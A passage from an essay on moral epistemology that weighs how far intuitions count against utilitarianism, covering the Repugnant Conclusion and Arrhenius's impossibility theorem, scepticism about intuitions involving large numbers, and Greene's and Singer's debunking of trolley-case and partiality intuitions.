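We would usually be unsure whether the debunking explanation is right, too. If we gave it an even chance, the probability of having the intuition if the theory were true would be halfway between 0.3 and 0.9, or 0.6. The theory's probability would then recover only to 0.4.

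The blog post *A Bayesian Analysis Of When Utilitarianism Diverges From Our Intuitions* makes the stronger claim that conflicts with our intuitions are not evidence against utilitarianism. It argues that there are endless possible moral cases and our intuitions are often wrong, so we should expect even the correct theory to conflict with many of them. But we also need to know how much conflict we would expect if utilitarianism were false. A conflict with probability 0.8 if the theory is true and 0.9 if it is false would still lower the theory's probability from 0.5 to about 0.47. The post is more convincing when it gives reasons to distrust particular intuitions, such as that people judging the transplant surgeon may be reacting to his bad character rather than to the act.

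### Huemer and Beckstead on which intuitions to trust

Huemer is an ethical intuitionist, meaning he thinks there are objective moral truths and that our justification for believing them ultimately comes from intuitions. Intuitionists have usually defended something close to common-sense morality, but Huemer thinks they should be more willing to revise it, because the evidence of bias counts against some intuitions more than others. He would distrust intuitions that favour oneself, one's own culture, or behaviour that helped our ancestors reproduce, especially when they don't fit with other intuitions.

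He also answers Street, who compared moral reflection to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. Suppose a detective separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two report the same number plate for the getaway car, and the other four each report a different one. The plate that two witnesses agree on is probably correct, even though most of the witnesses are wrong. Similarly, if only a third of our intuitions were accurate, we might recognise them because they fitted together.

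The analogy works only if the mistaken witnesses make unrelated mistakes. But natural selection might have given us mistaken intuitions that fit together well, such as that our children, our society and our species all matter more than others. So Huemer needs his other reply to Street, that we can use facts about where an intuition came from to cast doubt on it without relying on other moral intuitions. If Kumar and May are right, though, we also need a moral premise before we can use those facts to decide which intuitions to distrust.

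Huemer thinks abstract intuitions are less prone to emotional, cultural and evolutionary bias than intuitions about particular cases. For example, many people are horrified by the claim that it is acceptable to kill deformed infants, but few feel strongly about the principle that a being has a right to something only if it can desire it, even though philosophers have used that principle to defend infanticide. Our ancestors probably did little abstract reasoning, so natural selection had little opportunity to bias it.

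But abstract intuitions tend to overgeneralise, because people judge a general claim by the typical cases that come to mind. For example, it seems obvious that if one event caused another, the second wouldn't have happened without the first, until we imagine two assassins who fire at the same man. One bullet kills him, but if that assassin hadn't fired, the other bullet would have killed him.

Huemer has most confidence in what he calls formal intuitions, which constrain moral theories without implying that anything in particular is good or bad. One example is that if it is wrong to do one thing and wrong to do another, it is wrong to do both. Suppose you could take 1 unit of welfare from Ann to give Bob 2, and also take 1 from Bob to give Ann 2. Someone who thinks it wrong to harm one person for a slightly greater benefit to another may have to say that each action is wrong, and therefore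 that doing both is wrong. But doing both would leave Ann and Bob each 1 unit better off, and it is hard to see what would be wrong with that.

Huemer offers this to illustrate how a formal intuition could overturn a common moral belief, not as a proof. Someone could reply that taking welfare from Bob is no longer a wrongful harm if you also compensate him. Huemer says he sometimes sympathises with the intuitionist case for utilitarianism, but loses that sympathy when he remembers the surgeon example.

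Beckstead starts from similar evidence, but he doesn't give abstract intuitions special treatment. He points to the long history of people confidently accepting practices such as slavery, to psychological research on bias, and to proofs that some claims philosophers find compelling in population ethics can't all be true. He concludes that intuitions about both cases and principles are less reliable than most people believe. He also expects many moral biases to remain undiscovered because they are hard to detect.

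Beckstead compares moral philosophy to fitting a curve to measurements. A scientist whose instruments are unreliable shouldn't draw a curve through every point. The more error she expects, the more she should rely on what she had reason to believe before measuring, including her background theories and any preference for simple curves. He thinks we should treat intuitions the same way, and not reject an otherwise good moral theory because of a few counterexamples.

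Many counterexamples may count as little more than one if they are all alike. Beckstead compares them to repeated readings from a compass stuck pointing in roughly one direction.

Beckstead's advice does not automatically favour utilitarianism. He says that someone who already prefers simple theories might move towards act consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. But he doesn't try to show that simplicity is a guide to moral truth, and some philosophers deny that it is. Someone who doesn't prefer simple theories might instead become less sure of every theory after learning how unreliable intuitions are.

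### Principles also rest on intuitions

If we reject Ruth's intuition because people in equal need have equal claims, we are relying on another intuition. Huemer says this about Unger and Peter Singer, who criticise intuitions about particular cases but rely on the intuition that conspicuousness or distance is irrelevant. They can consistently trust some intuitions more than others, but they need a reason for choosing the ones they trust.

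The total view depends on the principle that the value of different people's lives can be added together. Huemer thinks natural selection is less likely to have influenced our intuitions about such principles than our attitudes to incest or children. But we may still be overgeneralising from cases where adding is compelling, such as saving two people instead of one, which are very different from choosing between A and Z. Beckstead thinks the average view attracted people in a similar way, because they were thinking about trade-offs between population size and quality of life when everyone was well off, and hadn't considered populations in agony.

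Suppose adding seems right to us, and that it is three times as likely to seem right if the total view is true as if it is false. That would raise the probability of the total view from 0.5 to 0.75. If the recoil from Z is independent evidence with the probabilities used earlier, it brings the probability back down to 0.5. Debunking only the recoil would leave it at 0.75, but debunking the appeal of adding as well would return it to 0.5, the same as if we trusted both intuitions. So a defender of the total view needs a reason to distrust the recoil that doesn't apply equally to the appeal of adding. One proposed reason is large number scepticism, the claim that we shouldn't trust intuitions about numbers too large for us to grasp.

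## Intuitions about large populations and small benefits

Large number scepticism would matter less if some theory could respect all our intuitions about populations, because we could then keep our intuition against Z without giving up any others. No theory can do this, and the intuitions conflict even for groups small enough to fit in a room.

| | Who lives there | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
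| P | 10 people at 10 | 100 | 10 |
| P+ | The same 10 people at 11, and 10 others at 1 | 120 | 6 |
| Q | The same 20 people, all at 7 | 140 | 7 |

The literature usually calls these populations A, A+ and B. P+ seems better than P, because the original ten have gained and the other ten have lives worth living. Q seems better than P+, because the same twenty people have more welfare in total and share it equally. But then Q must be better than P, although everyone in P is better off than anyone in Q.

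We can repeat this by raising the twenty people in Q to 8, adding twenty more at 1, and then putting all forty at 5. Each round doubles the population. If we keep making the gains and the newcomers' welfare smaller, the final welfare level can be as close to zero as we like.

Parfit presented an argument of this kind in 1984. In his version the original people gain nothing when the others are added, so he called it the Mere Addition Paradox, and he thought that a mere addition might leave the world neither better nor worse. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) blocks that reply by giving the original people a small gain, a change he calls benign addition. It also shows that one round is enough to get from A to Z if it adds enough people. Suppose we raise the 10 billion people in A from 100 to 101 and add 9.99 trillion others at 0.01. Average welfare is then about 0.11, so putting everyone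 at 0.2 increases the total and equalizes welfare, and the result is Z.

### The price of rejecting each premise

Most opponents of the argument reject benign addition. Supporters of the average view have to reject it, since average welfare falls from 10 in P to 6 in P+. Critical-level theorists, who think a life improves the world only if its welfare is above some positive level, also reject it. If that level is 5, each life counts for its welfare minus 5. P then scores 50, P+ scores 20 and Q scores 40, so P is best.

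These theorists have to say that P+ is worse than P even though everyone in P+ has reason to be glad of it. The original ten gain a unit each, and the others would rather live at 1 than not at all. Someone might object that the newcomers' gladness shouldn't count, because people who never exist miss nothing. Huemer replies that even if we ignore the newcomers, the original ten are better off in P+.

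Huemer thinks a bias makes us undervalue people who don't exist yet. In his example, Jon and Mary ask a friend whether to have a third child, who would have a good life but leave them slightly worse off. The friend says it would be better not to. They have the child anyway, name her Sally, and everything goes as expected. Twenty years later, the friend says over dinner that it would have been better if Sally had never been born. Most people would find the advice reasonable and the remark outrageous, though both seem to make the same claim. Huemer trusts the later reaction because by then we can sympathise with Sally. But the remark could be outrageous and still true, and most of us would be reluctant to say it in front of Sally even if we believed it.

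Few people object to the step from P+ to Q, since almost nobody thinks equality is bad in itself. But the step conflicts with Parfit's later idea that no quantity of lesser goods can outweigh the best ones. If the ten people at 11 have Mozart, and equal shares would leave all twenty with what Parfit called muzak and potatoes, he could prefer P+ to Q. Huemer objects that Mozart is only slightly better than Haydn, and so on down to Enya in similarly small steps. For Parfit to be right, there must be a point in this series where no amount of the lesser good makes up for losing the greater, and it is hard to see how a slight difference in quality could matter that much.

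Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels reject transitivity, the principle that if Q is better than P+ and P+ is better than P, then Q is better than P. The usual objection is that someone who ranks the three in a circle could lose money forever, paying a little to exchange P for P+, a little more for Q, and a little more to get back to P. Some philosophers reply that it isn't always rational to choose the better of two options.

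Huemer also argues against circular rankings without appealing to choice. He supposes four unrelated goods, with W better than X, X better than Y, Y better than V, and V better than W. W and Y together should be better than X and V together, because W is better than X and Y is better than V. But X and V together should also be better than W and Y, because X is better than Y and V is better than W. The two pairs can't each be better than the other.

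Suppose someone's intuition makes her 95 per cent sure that Z isn't better than A. The three premises together imply that Z is better, so she must think there is at least a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them is false. She must therefore give at least one premise a probability of about 68 per cent or less. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each premise must instead think that Z has at least a 70 per cent chance of being better. Both people are consistent, and the argument doesn't show whose probabilities we should adopt.

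### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

A cleverer theory might seem to offer a way out. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved in 2000 that it would have problems too. He considered theories that rank populations by welfare and satisfy three conditions:

- If two populations are the same size and everyone in X is better off than anyone in Y, then X is better.
- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than those who already exist, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still.
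- If the numbers are large enough, adding many people with excellent lives and one person whose life is slightly worse than nothing is at least as good as adding equally many people in total with lives barely worth living.

Every such theory implies at least one of three unwelcome conclusions. The first is the Repugnant Conclusion. The second is the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people whose lives are worse than nothing than people whose lives are worth living. The third is that a population with equal welfare can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with less total welfare.

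The average view implies the Sadistic Conclusion. If ten people are at 100, adding one person at −1 lowers the average to about 91, while adding a hundred people at 1 lowers it to 10. Critical-level theories can have even worse implications. If the critical level is 5, a million people in torment at −100 score −105 million, and 27 million people at 1 score −108 million, so the population with lives worth living counts as worse than the one in torment.

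On other theories, each extra life adds less value as the population grows. The value of having a child then depends on how many ancient Egyptians there were, and perhaps on how happy they were. Parfit thought these facts could not be relevant.

Of the conclusions on Arrhenius's list, the total view implies only the Repugnant Conclusion, which is one reason to think we should give up the intuition against it. But Arrhenius also described a Very Repugnant Conclusion, on which a population can be better than A even though many of its members have terrible lives. A billion people at −100 and 6 trillion at 0.2 have 1.1 trillion units of welfare between them, compared with 1 trillion in A, so on the total view they are the better population. Someone who accepted that Z is better than A because lives worth living add up might still reject this.

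Budolfson and Spears (2022) note in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that formal proofs show that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion requires rejecting some plausible principle. People who reflect until their views are consistent will therefore have to give up at least one intuition about populations, but the proofs don't ensure that they will all give up the same one.

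### Judging bridges by eye

The proofs don't show which intuition to distrust, so defenders of the total view have looked for independent reasons to distrust the intuition against it. Broome (2004), in *Weighing Lives*, compares moral judgment to engineering. When people built bridges from logs, they could judge a log by eye because they had handled wood all their lives. When they began spanning wide rivers with steel, judging by eye misled them. The cables of a suspension bridge, for example, look too thin to hold it up, so engineers had to calculate. We developed our moral intuitions by dealing with a few people at a time, so Broome thinks we have to rely on theory when judging populations of tens of billions.

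Broome grants that moral mistakes never reveal themselves the way an engineer's mistakes do when a bridge falls down, and concludes that we must take exceptional care over our theory. But the same fact should also make us less confident in the theory. Most of our experience is with choices that affect a fixed group of people. The total and average views agree about those choices, so we can't use that experience to decide which view to apply to Z.

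Huemer lists four errors that could produce the recoil even if Z were better. One is an egoistic bias, where we imagine living in each population and ask which life we would prefer. Torbjörn Tännsjö proposed a fairer test, in which we compare a certain life in Z with a small chance of a life in A and otherwise no life at all. A has a thousandth as many people as Z, so the chance would be 1 in 1,000. Since welfare in A is 100, the expected value is 0.1, less than the 0.2 everyone gets in Z. The test corrects for the bias, but it also treats not existing as welfare 0 and multiplies welfare by probability. Someone who rejects the total view has little reason to accept both steps.

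Huemer also thinks we misjudge large numbers. Imagining a billion people feels much like imagining a million, so our feelings about a population depend mostly on how well its members are doing, and hardly at all on how many there are. Since the case for Z rests entirely on how many people it contains, he expects us to recoil from it whether or not numbers matter morally.

Huemer also thinks we are bad at adding up small quantities. People are more willing to wear seat belts when they hear the risk of injury over a lifetime than when they hear the risk per trip. His other example is a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick. Most people guess that folding it in half fifty times would make it less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles thick. The folding example is a poor comparison because each fold doubles the thickness, whereas each extra person in Z adds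 only 0.2. People who underestimate repeated doubling may still be good at repeated addition. The seat belt example is more relevant, since the small risks of separate trips do roughly add up.

The remaining error is mistaking a life barely worth living for a bad one, which doesn't depend on how many people there are.

### Birds in oil ponds

Much of the evidence that we respond badly to scale comes from surveys about the environment. In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people in shopping malls how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. On average, the groups offered $80, $78 and $88.

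The offers rose by a tenth when the number of birds rose a hundredfold. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that answers like these express attitudes rather than economic preferences. Perhaps people picture a single bird soaked in oil, and their offers reflect how bad that makes them feel. The online essay *Scope Insensitivity* also mentions the hypothesis that people are paying for the satisfaction of having done their duty, which might cost $80 however many birds there are.

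People can respond similarly when human lives are at stake. According to *Scope Insensitivity*, when a study raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, the average amount people offered to pay rose only from $3.78 to $15.23. If our concern for a population grew with its size at the same rate, a thousand times as many people would seem only about 4.5 times as important. If we then multiplied this importance by average welfare to judge a population, A would score 100 and Z 0.9, although Z has twice A's total welfare.

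These surveys are weaker evidence about Z than they appear. Critics of the bird study point out that respondents also read what share of all the birds was at risk, and the shares ran only from "much less than 1 per cent" to "about 2 per cent". A respondent thinking about the whole population might reasonably treat all three losses as small. People also have limited budgets, so nobody could be expected to offer $8,000 for the largest number.

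Other surveys find some response to scale. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, analysed how much people in Norway would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in the Arctic. Respondents were willing to pay 1,869 kroner on average to prevent a very large spill and 1,086 to prevent a small one. No other difference between sizes was statistically significant, and further analysis suggested that several confounding factors had affected the result.

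Each person in the bird study also saw only one number, so none of them said that 200,000 deaths were no worse than 2,000, and they would probably have denied it if asked. Someone comparing A and Z sees both population sizes and can work out both totals. She may still recoil from Z, but she has noticed the difference in numbers, which the respondents had little chance to notice.

In *Against Large Number Scepticism*, Mogensen (2022) also considers evidence that people's concern levels off as the number of deaths rises, that the brain's basic systems for handling numbers have limits, and that single victims move people more than groups do. He argues that none of this evidence justifies distrusting intuitions about the Repugnant Conclusion. He also rejects Broome's and Huemer's more philosophical arguments for distrusting them.

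### Ten people and ten thousand

We can test the sceptic's explanation by dividing both populations by a billion. A becomes 10 people at 100, and Z becomes 10,000 people at 0.2, about the crowd at a minor football match. The totals are 1,000 and 2,000, so Z is still better on the total view. Anyone who still prefers A has an intuition that doesn't depend on grasping billions or trillions. She may even find the smaller comparison more troubling, because she can picture everyone in it.

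A sceptic could say that our intuitions fail here because the trade-off is extreme. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson thinks extreme trade-offs are the problem, rather than large numbers as such, and the crowd still outnumbers the ten by a thousand to one. *Why we should distrust the repugnant intuition* draws on Broome and Gustafsson to defend scepticism about the intuition. The revised explanation is plausible, but it gives up much of what made the bridge example persuasive. People make judgments about tens and thousands of people all the time, so it is harder to argue that their intuitions have no experience to draw on.

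### Torture and hangnails

Trade-offs between one great loss and many small ones raise the same problem, even when the population is fixed. Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, compares two years of excruciating torture for one person with a minute of very mild hangnail pain for each of many others. Many people think that no number of hangnail pains could be worse than the torture. Pummer grants that we can't imagine billions of years of hangnail pain, and asks what we would think if we could.

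Pummer begins with amounts we can imagine. Two years of torture seems worse than four years' worth of hangnail pains, which is about 2 million of them. It also seems worse than 8 years' worth, 16, and so on up to 128, and many people are as confident about 128 years as they are about four. Pummer argues that if we would change our minds at some larger number, our confidence should fall as we approach it. Since it doesn't, he thinks we have reason to believe we would still judge the torture worse even if we could imagine any number of hangnail pains.

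The weak point in this argument is that the larger number might be far greater than the small ones we consider. We are as sure that Mount Everest outweighs 128 specks of dust as that it outweighs 4, but, as Huemer points out, a big enough pile of dust would outweigh the mountain. Pummer could fairly reply that we know this only because we know that weights add up, and that we don't know the same about pains. But then steady confidence at small numbers is good evidence only if we already doubt that pains add up, which is what the two sides disagree about.

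Pummer also considers an argument in the other direction. Ten thousand hangnail pains, or about a week's worth, might seem worse than one second of torture, and 20,000 might seem worse than two seconds. At the same rate, about 631 billion hangnail pains would match two years of torture. He replies that many people lose confidence in the comparison once the torture lasts for minutes or hours.

Two years of torture may be worse than the sum of its seconds, since it can destroy a person in ways that a single second can't. But if it were a thousand times worse, a thousand times as many hangnails would still outweigh it. Anyone who thinks no number of hangnails could outweigh two years of torture has to accept that there is some length of torture at which this becomes true. It seems odd that enough hangnails could outweigh torture just short of that length, but that no number could if it lasted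 one second longer. Parfit had the same problem with Mozart and Haydn.

Huemer borrows a more familiar example from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. If no amount of inconvenience could be as bad as a death, we should lower speed limits drastically, since that would save lives and only slow people down. Hardly anyone wants this. But drivers share both the risk and the convenience, and each can reasonably think that getting home sooner is worth a tiny chance of dying. The torture victim gets nothing from other people's freedom from hangnails, and the woman who loses 50 units of welfare so that 1,000 others can gain 0.1 each gets nothing from their gains. Our attitude to speed limits therefore shows that we accept some deaths for the sake of convenience, but not that we may impose all the harm on one person.

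### What a life in Z is like

Even someone who is good with numbers may picture Z wrongly. Huemer observes that a realistic life mixes many kinds of good and bad, so we could easily mistake a life at −1 for one at 2. Imagining a simpler life may not help. If we imagine only a lifetime of uniform, mild pleasure, we may react to how boring it would be for us, although by stipulation the person living it isn't bored.

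In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, Tännsjö (2020) suggests that lives in Z may be much like ordinary lives in well-ordered countries, with ups and downs that nearly cancel out. If so, Z would resemble a very large Sweden, and we might find it hard to imagine how much better the lives in A would be.

If Tännsjö is right that a comfortable life in a rich country is only just worth living, then a slightly harder life isn't worth living. Billions of people have much harder lives, and most of them seem to want to go on living. They might be mistaken about how good their lives are, but Tännsjö would need strong evidence to show it.

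His other argument doesn't depend on the estimate. If the recoil is about populations as such, he says, we should feel it whatever the lives in A and Z contain. He imagines an A of ten billion blue whales who spend eighty contented years eating krill, each with welfare 1,000. In his Z, billions and billions of ordinary people spend a third of their lives asleep, a third anxious or grieving and a third happy, each with a total welfare of 1. Many people wouldn't find it obvious that the whales' world is better.

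Tännsjö also imagines an A whose people live as we do but for many hundreds of years, while in Z the generations follow one another. In another version, A is the last generation on Earth, which uses up everything, and Z is millions of years of further life at a modest level. Preferring Z seems less repugnant in all these cases. The online essay *Mediocre masses are not what's repugnant* describes a variant in which the usual intuition reverses. It suggests that we may care more about a life's best moments than about how good the life is overall.

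Parfit distinguished a roller-coaster Z, in which great goods and great evils almost cancel out, from a drab Z, in which all people have is muzak and potatoes. He admitted that it would be less repugnant to call Z better than A if Z kept all the best things in life, though spread thinly.

Tännsjö concludes that people recoil from particular details rather than from the Repugnant Conclusion itself. He may be right about why they recoil, but the Repugnant Conclusion is that for *any* large population of excellent lives, a sufficiently large population of lives barely worth living would be better. As Tännsjö acknowledges, one counterexample would make this false. A critic can therefore give up the whales and rely on a drab Z, provided her intuition about that case is trustworthy. She would also need to explain why drabness matters beyond its effect on people's welfare, which the comparison already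 takes into account.

### The joint statement of 2021

In 2021, Zuber and colleagues, a group of 29 scholars, declared that a theory isn't inadequate merely because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They added that a theory's other properties are important and may prove decisive, and that we shouldn't doubt the existence or coherence of ethics merely because many plausible principles lead to the conclusion. They believe the conclusion now gets too much attention, and that avoiding it should no longer be the main aim of research in population ethics.

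Some signatories rely on the four errors that Huemer lists, and some read the impossibility theorems as arguments for the conclusion. Others point out that theories famous for avoiding it have similar implications when we add people to an existing population. Suppose 1,000 people have had terrible lives at −10. Adding ten people at 100 would raise the average to about −8.9, while adding a million people at 0.2 would raise it to about 0.19. On the average view, adding the million lives barely worth living is therefore better, even though Z is not better than A.

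Other signatories doubt that the question is clear enough to answer, because we may have to decide which populations are better before we can say what makes a life worth living. Still others start from the view that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. If A and Z share no members, and nobody in Z could have had a better life, this view may give no reason to prefer A.

Some also argue that Z would never be a real option. Huemer supports a similar claim by describing how crowding would affect welfare. Suppose, for example, that average welfare is 100 minus the population in billions. Total welfare is then highest, at 2,500 billion units, with 50 billion people at 50 each. With 99 billion people at 1 each, it is only 99 billion. In a world like this, a total utilitarian would want a large population, but she would stop well before lives became barely worth living. That should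 reassure anyone who worries about what total utilitarians would do, though it doesn't bear on whether Z is better than A.

The number of signatories adds little to these arguments, but the statement may still discourage referees from rejecting a paper merely because its theory implies the conclusion.

Zuber and colleagues leave open whether avoiding the repugnant conclusion is desirable, so someone can agree with them and still think that our recoil from it is strong evidence against the total view. Someone who is certain that Z isn't better than A can't agree with them, because she must reject any theory that implies it is. Other philosophers are still looking for ways to avoid the conclusion. *How to avoid the repugnant conclusion* (Chang 2022) examines the series of small steps that Parfit thought led from excellent lives to Z.

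## Intuitions against harming and in favour of one's own people

Someone could accept that Z is better than A and still refuse to kill one man to save five. She would be rejecting only total utilitarianism's claim about duty, as would a father who thinks he may save his own child instead of two strangers. Large number scepticism doesn't discredit either intuition, because both cases involve only a few people. The best-known attempts to discredit these intuitions come from Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene, who appeal to our evolutionary history and to experiments on how people judge such cases.

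### The footbridge, the switch and the loop

The switch and footbridge cases are the usual versions of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's Switch and Push, with a runaway trolley in place of the boxcar. In the footbridge case, you are on a bridge over the track next to a very large stranger, whose body would stop the trolley if you pushed him off. Most people say you should divert the trolley in the switch case but must not push the stranger in the footbridge case. The number of lives at stake is the same in both, so if both answers are right, some other difference between the cases must matter morally.

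One suggestion is that the doctrine of double effect distinguishes the two cases, since you need the stranger's body to stop the trolley, whereas the person on the side track merely happens to be there. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, answers with a third case, in which the side track loops back towards the five and the large stranger is lying on it. If you throw the switch, the trolley will hit him and stop, so you will be using him as you would on the bridge. Yet Singer says most people think it right to throw the switch. Other proposed principles have had similar problems, and he thinks we should stop looking for one and ask why we have these intuitions.

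For most of our evolutionary history, people lived in small groups and could hurt one another only at close range, by hitting, strangling or using a stick or stone. Singer thinks we have inherited quick emotional responses to violence of that kind. Railway switches are far too recent for us to have evolved any response to killing someone with one. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We judge the two cases differently because pushing someone resembles the violence our ancestors faced and throwing a switch does not.
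2. It makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was available a million years ago.
3. So our different responses give us no reason to think that the cases differ morally.

The second premise is a moral claim, and Singer accepts that he needs one.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that we should judge the cases alike. Singer concludes that we should push, because five deaths are a greater tragedy than one, but we could instead conclude that we shouldn't throw the switch. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who helped make these cases famous, moved towards the second view. By 2008, according to Berker (2009) in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, she thought the trolley's driver may turn it but a bystander may not.

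### What Greene found

Greene suspected that the thought of pushing someone triggers emotional alarm but the thought of throwing a switch does not, so in the switch case people weigh costs and benefits. On this dual-process theory, automatic emotion drives typically deontological judgments, such as "don't push", while slower, more controlled reasoning drives typically utilitarian ones.

To test the theory, Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered about sixty dilemmas. Some were "personal", like the footbridge case, and others "impersonal", like the switch case. The rest, such as one about harvesting turnips, had nothing to do with morality. They began with two groups of nine people and later added 32 more. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that neuroscientists link to emotion, including the amygdala, while impersonal ones produced more in areas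 linked to abstract reasoning and working memory.

Greene and his colleagues also reported that people took longer to approve of the act in personal dilemmas than to reject it, 6.8 seconds on average against 5.0. Singer gave this result much weight because it suggested that the people who would push had felt the same aversion as everyone else but overcame it by reasoning. But the personal dilemmas included one about an architect who could push his unpleasant boss off a building. Nearly everybody rejects that quickly, which lowers the average time for rejections. Berker points out that when Greene's team removed such cases, they found no reliable difference.

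The way Greene's team sorted the dilemmas was also doubtful. They counted a dilemma as personal if the act would seriously injure a particular person by creating a new threat instead of redirecting an existing one. The philosopher Frances Kamm had already described a counterexample. Five people are sitting on a giant revolving tray in the path of a trolley. You can save them by pushing the tray round, but it will crush a bystander. This dilemma is personal by the team's definition, but Kamm thinks you may push the tray. Greene later admitted that the definition was wrong. Separately, five moral philosophers reviewed the dilemmas, and most of them saw a choice between a deontological and a utilitarian option in only 5 of 19 personal cases and 10 of 22 impersonal ones.

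Later evidence for the theory is stronger. Caviola and Greene cite several studies of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps bring emotion into decisions. These patients often do well on intelligence tests, but they are unusually willing to sacrifice one person in cases like the footbridge. This supports the claim that emotion holds most people back. But Berker notes that many such patients make disastrous decisions in their own lives, which casts some doubt on the view that we would judge better without the emotion.

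### Why emotional responses might mislead

Even if the dual-process theory is broadly right, we can't yet conclude anything about whether you may push the stranger, since emotions might be a good way of noticing what is wrong. Greene has given two main reasons for distrusting them in this case.

One is that the footbridge case is unfamiliar. Butterfill, in *Lecture 06*, a handout for a course on moral psychology, sums up Greene's 2014 view as the claim that judgments about unfamiliar moral scenarios are generally unreliable. Caviola and Greene explain how this might happen. We learn to attach feelings directly to kinds of action, according to how such actions have turned out in the past. Pushing people off high places has nearly always turned out badly, so it feels wrong even in a made-up case where it saves lives. The argument can be put like this:

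1. An automatic emotional response to an action reflects what that kind of action has usually led to.
2. Such a response is unreliable where the action has very different results.
3. In the footbridge case, an action that usually does great harm prevents a greater harm.
4. So our response to pushing the stranger is unreliable.

The second premise is the weak one. It is plausible if the response is meant to warn us about bad results. But a deontologist thinks that pushing the stranger wrongs him whatever the results, and that the response is working properly when it persists even though the results are good. Berker similarly objects to calling such responses rough shortcuts, because we have no agreed right answers in ethics to test them against.

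Greene's other reason is that our responses depend on features that don't matter. Berker reconstructs the argument from Greene's *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008) and from Singer's article:

1. The emotional processing behind deontological intuitions responds to whatever makes a dilemma personal rather than impersonal.
2. What makes a dilemma personal rather than impersonal is morally irrelevant.
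3. So this processing responds to morally irrelevant factors.
4. So deontological intuitions, unlike consequentialist ones, carry no weight.

Greene has since replaced "personal" with a more exact concept, personal force, which means that the agent's own muscles supply the force that strikes the victim. In one study, 31 per cent of people approved of pushing the man off the bridge with their hands, while 59 per cent approved of dropping him through a trapdoor by hitting a switch. In both cases he dies and his body stops the trolley, but only pushing him involves personal force. A later study across 45 countries also found that personal force affects people's judgments.

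### Berker's objection

Berker thinks this is Singer and Greene's best argument, but that it fails. We don't know exactly which features trigger deontological intuitions, so we can't be sure that the first premise is true. If we found out, the second premise might look less plausible. It is easy to say that being "up close" to a victim is irrelevant, but much harder to say that about creating a new threat to someone's life, which was part of Greene's original definition.

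The conclusion also doesn't follow from the earlier steps. Utilitarian intuitions may ignore something relevant, even if deontological intuitions respond to something irrelevant. A deontologist will say that utilitarian intuitions ignore the separateness of persons, because the five people's gain does nothing to make up for the stranger's loss. To decide who is right, we would have to go back to the old argument about which features of an action matter.

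Berker's main objection is that the brain scans add nothing to the argument. The argument is just as persuasive without the word "emotional", and it would be unaffected if a single brain process produced both kinds of judgment or if the evolutionary story were false. It depends on which features our intuitions respond to and whether those features matter, and brain scans can't establish whether they matter. A defender who relies on the emotional or evolved character of the intuitions therefore has a bad argument, while one who relies on a moral judgment about which features are relevant doesn't need the neuroscience.

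Greene (2010) first replied in the unfinished *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*. In their later essay, he and Caviola accept that calling personal force "morally incidental" is a value judgment, which no experiment could establish. But they think nearly everyone shares it, including people who reject utilitarianism. If a desperate friend rang you from a footbridge to ask what to do, you wouldn't ask whether he would have to use his hands or could use a trapdoor. An uncontroversial moral judgment, combined with a discovery about what influences our intuitions, can then lead to a conclusion that is far from obvious.

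This seems a good answer to part of Berker's objection. We can't always tell by introspection what our intuitions respond to. Someone who refuses to push the man may sincerely say that she objects to using him, and only an experiment would reveal that her answer partly depends on whether she has to touch him. Kahane, in *The Armchair and the Trolley*, also defends experimental work in ethics. But in the experiment that matters here, researchers simply asked people what they thought of two cases. Berker still seems right that the scans add nothing to it.

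The result also explains less than Greene needs. In that study, 69 per cent did not approve of pushing the man, and 41 per cent did not approve of using the trapdoor. Removing personal force therefore lowered the figure by only 28 percentage points. Many of the remaining 41 per cent may object to using the man as a means, which, unlike touching him, philosophers have long thought relevant. Some may not have believed the story. Berker reports that people in one of Greene's studies were more likely to reject the sacrifice if they doubted that it would really save the five. Those people may have been applying a sound utilitarian principle to a case in which the sacrifice might not work.

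If Singer wants us to push, then, he needs a moral argument for pushing as well as a psychological explanation of our reluctance. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *Arguments for Utilitarianism*, take one from the philosopher Caspar Hare. In his version, all six people are inside suitcases, one on the bridge and five on the track, and someone has shuffled the suitcases so that nobody knows who is where. Toppling the suitcase off the bridge raises each person's chance of survival from 1 in 6 to 5 in 6. All six would want you to do it, and it is hard to see whom you would protect by refusing. This is a strong argument for toppling the suitcase, but a weaker one for pushing the stranger in the original case, because he knows which of the six he is and has good reason to object.

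### Children, compatriots and people who like the same colour

Singer gives a similar explanation of why we favour our own. David Hume observed that a man naturally loves his children more than his nephews, his nephews more than his cousins and his cousins more than strangers, and that our ideas of duty follow the same order. Evolutionary theory provides an explanation for this order that Hume lacked. We share more genes with our children than with our cousins, so genes that made people favour relatives in this order were more likely to spread.

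Loyalty to a wider group may have a related source. Small groups competed with one another, and a group that rewarded its members for taking risks on its behalf could do better than one that didn't. Returning favours also helped, as it does among monkeys that pick parasites off each other and turn on those that don't reciprocate. Singer thinks selection between whole species is too slow and rare to have given us a similar concern for human beings in general.

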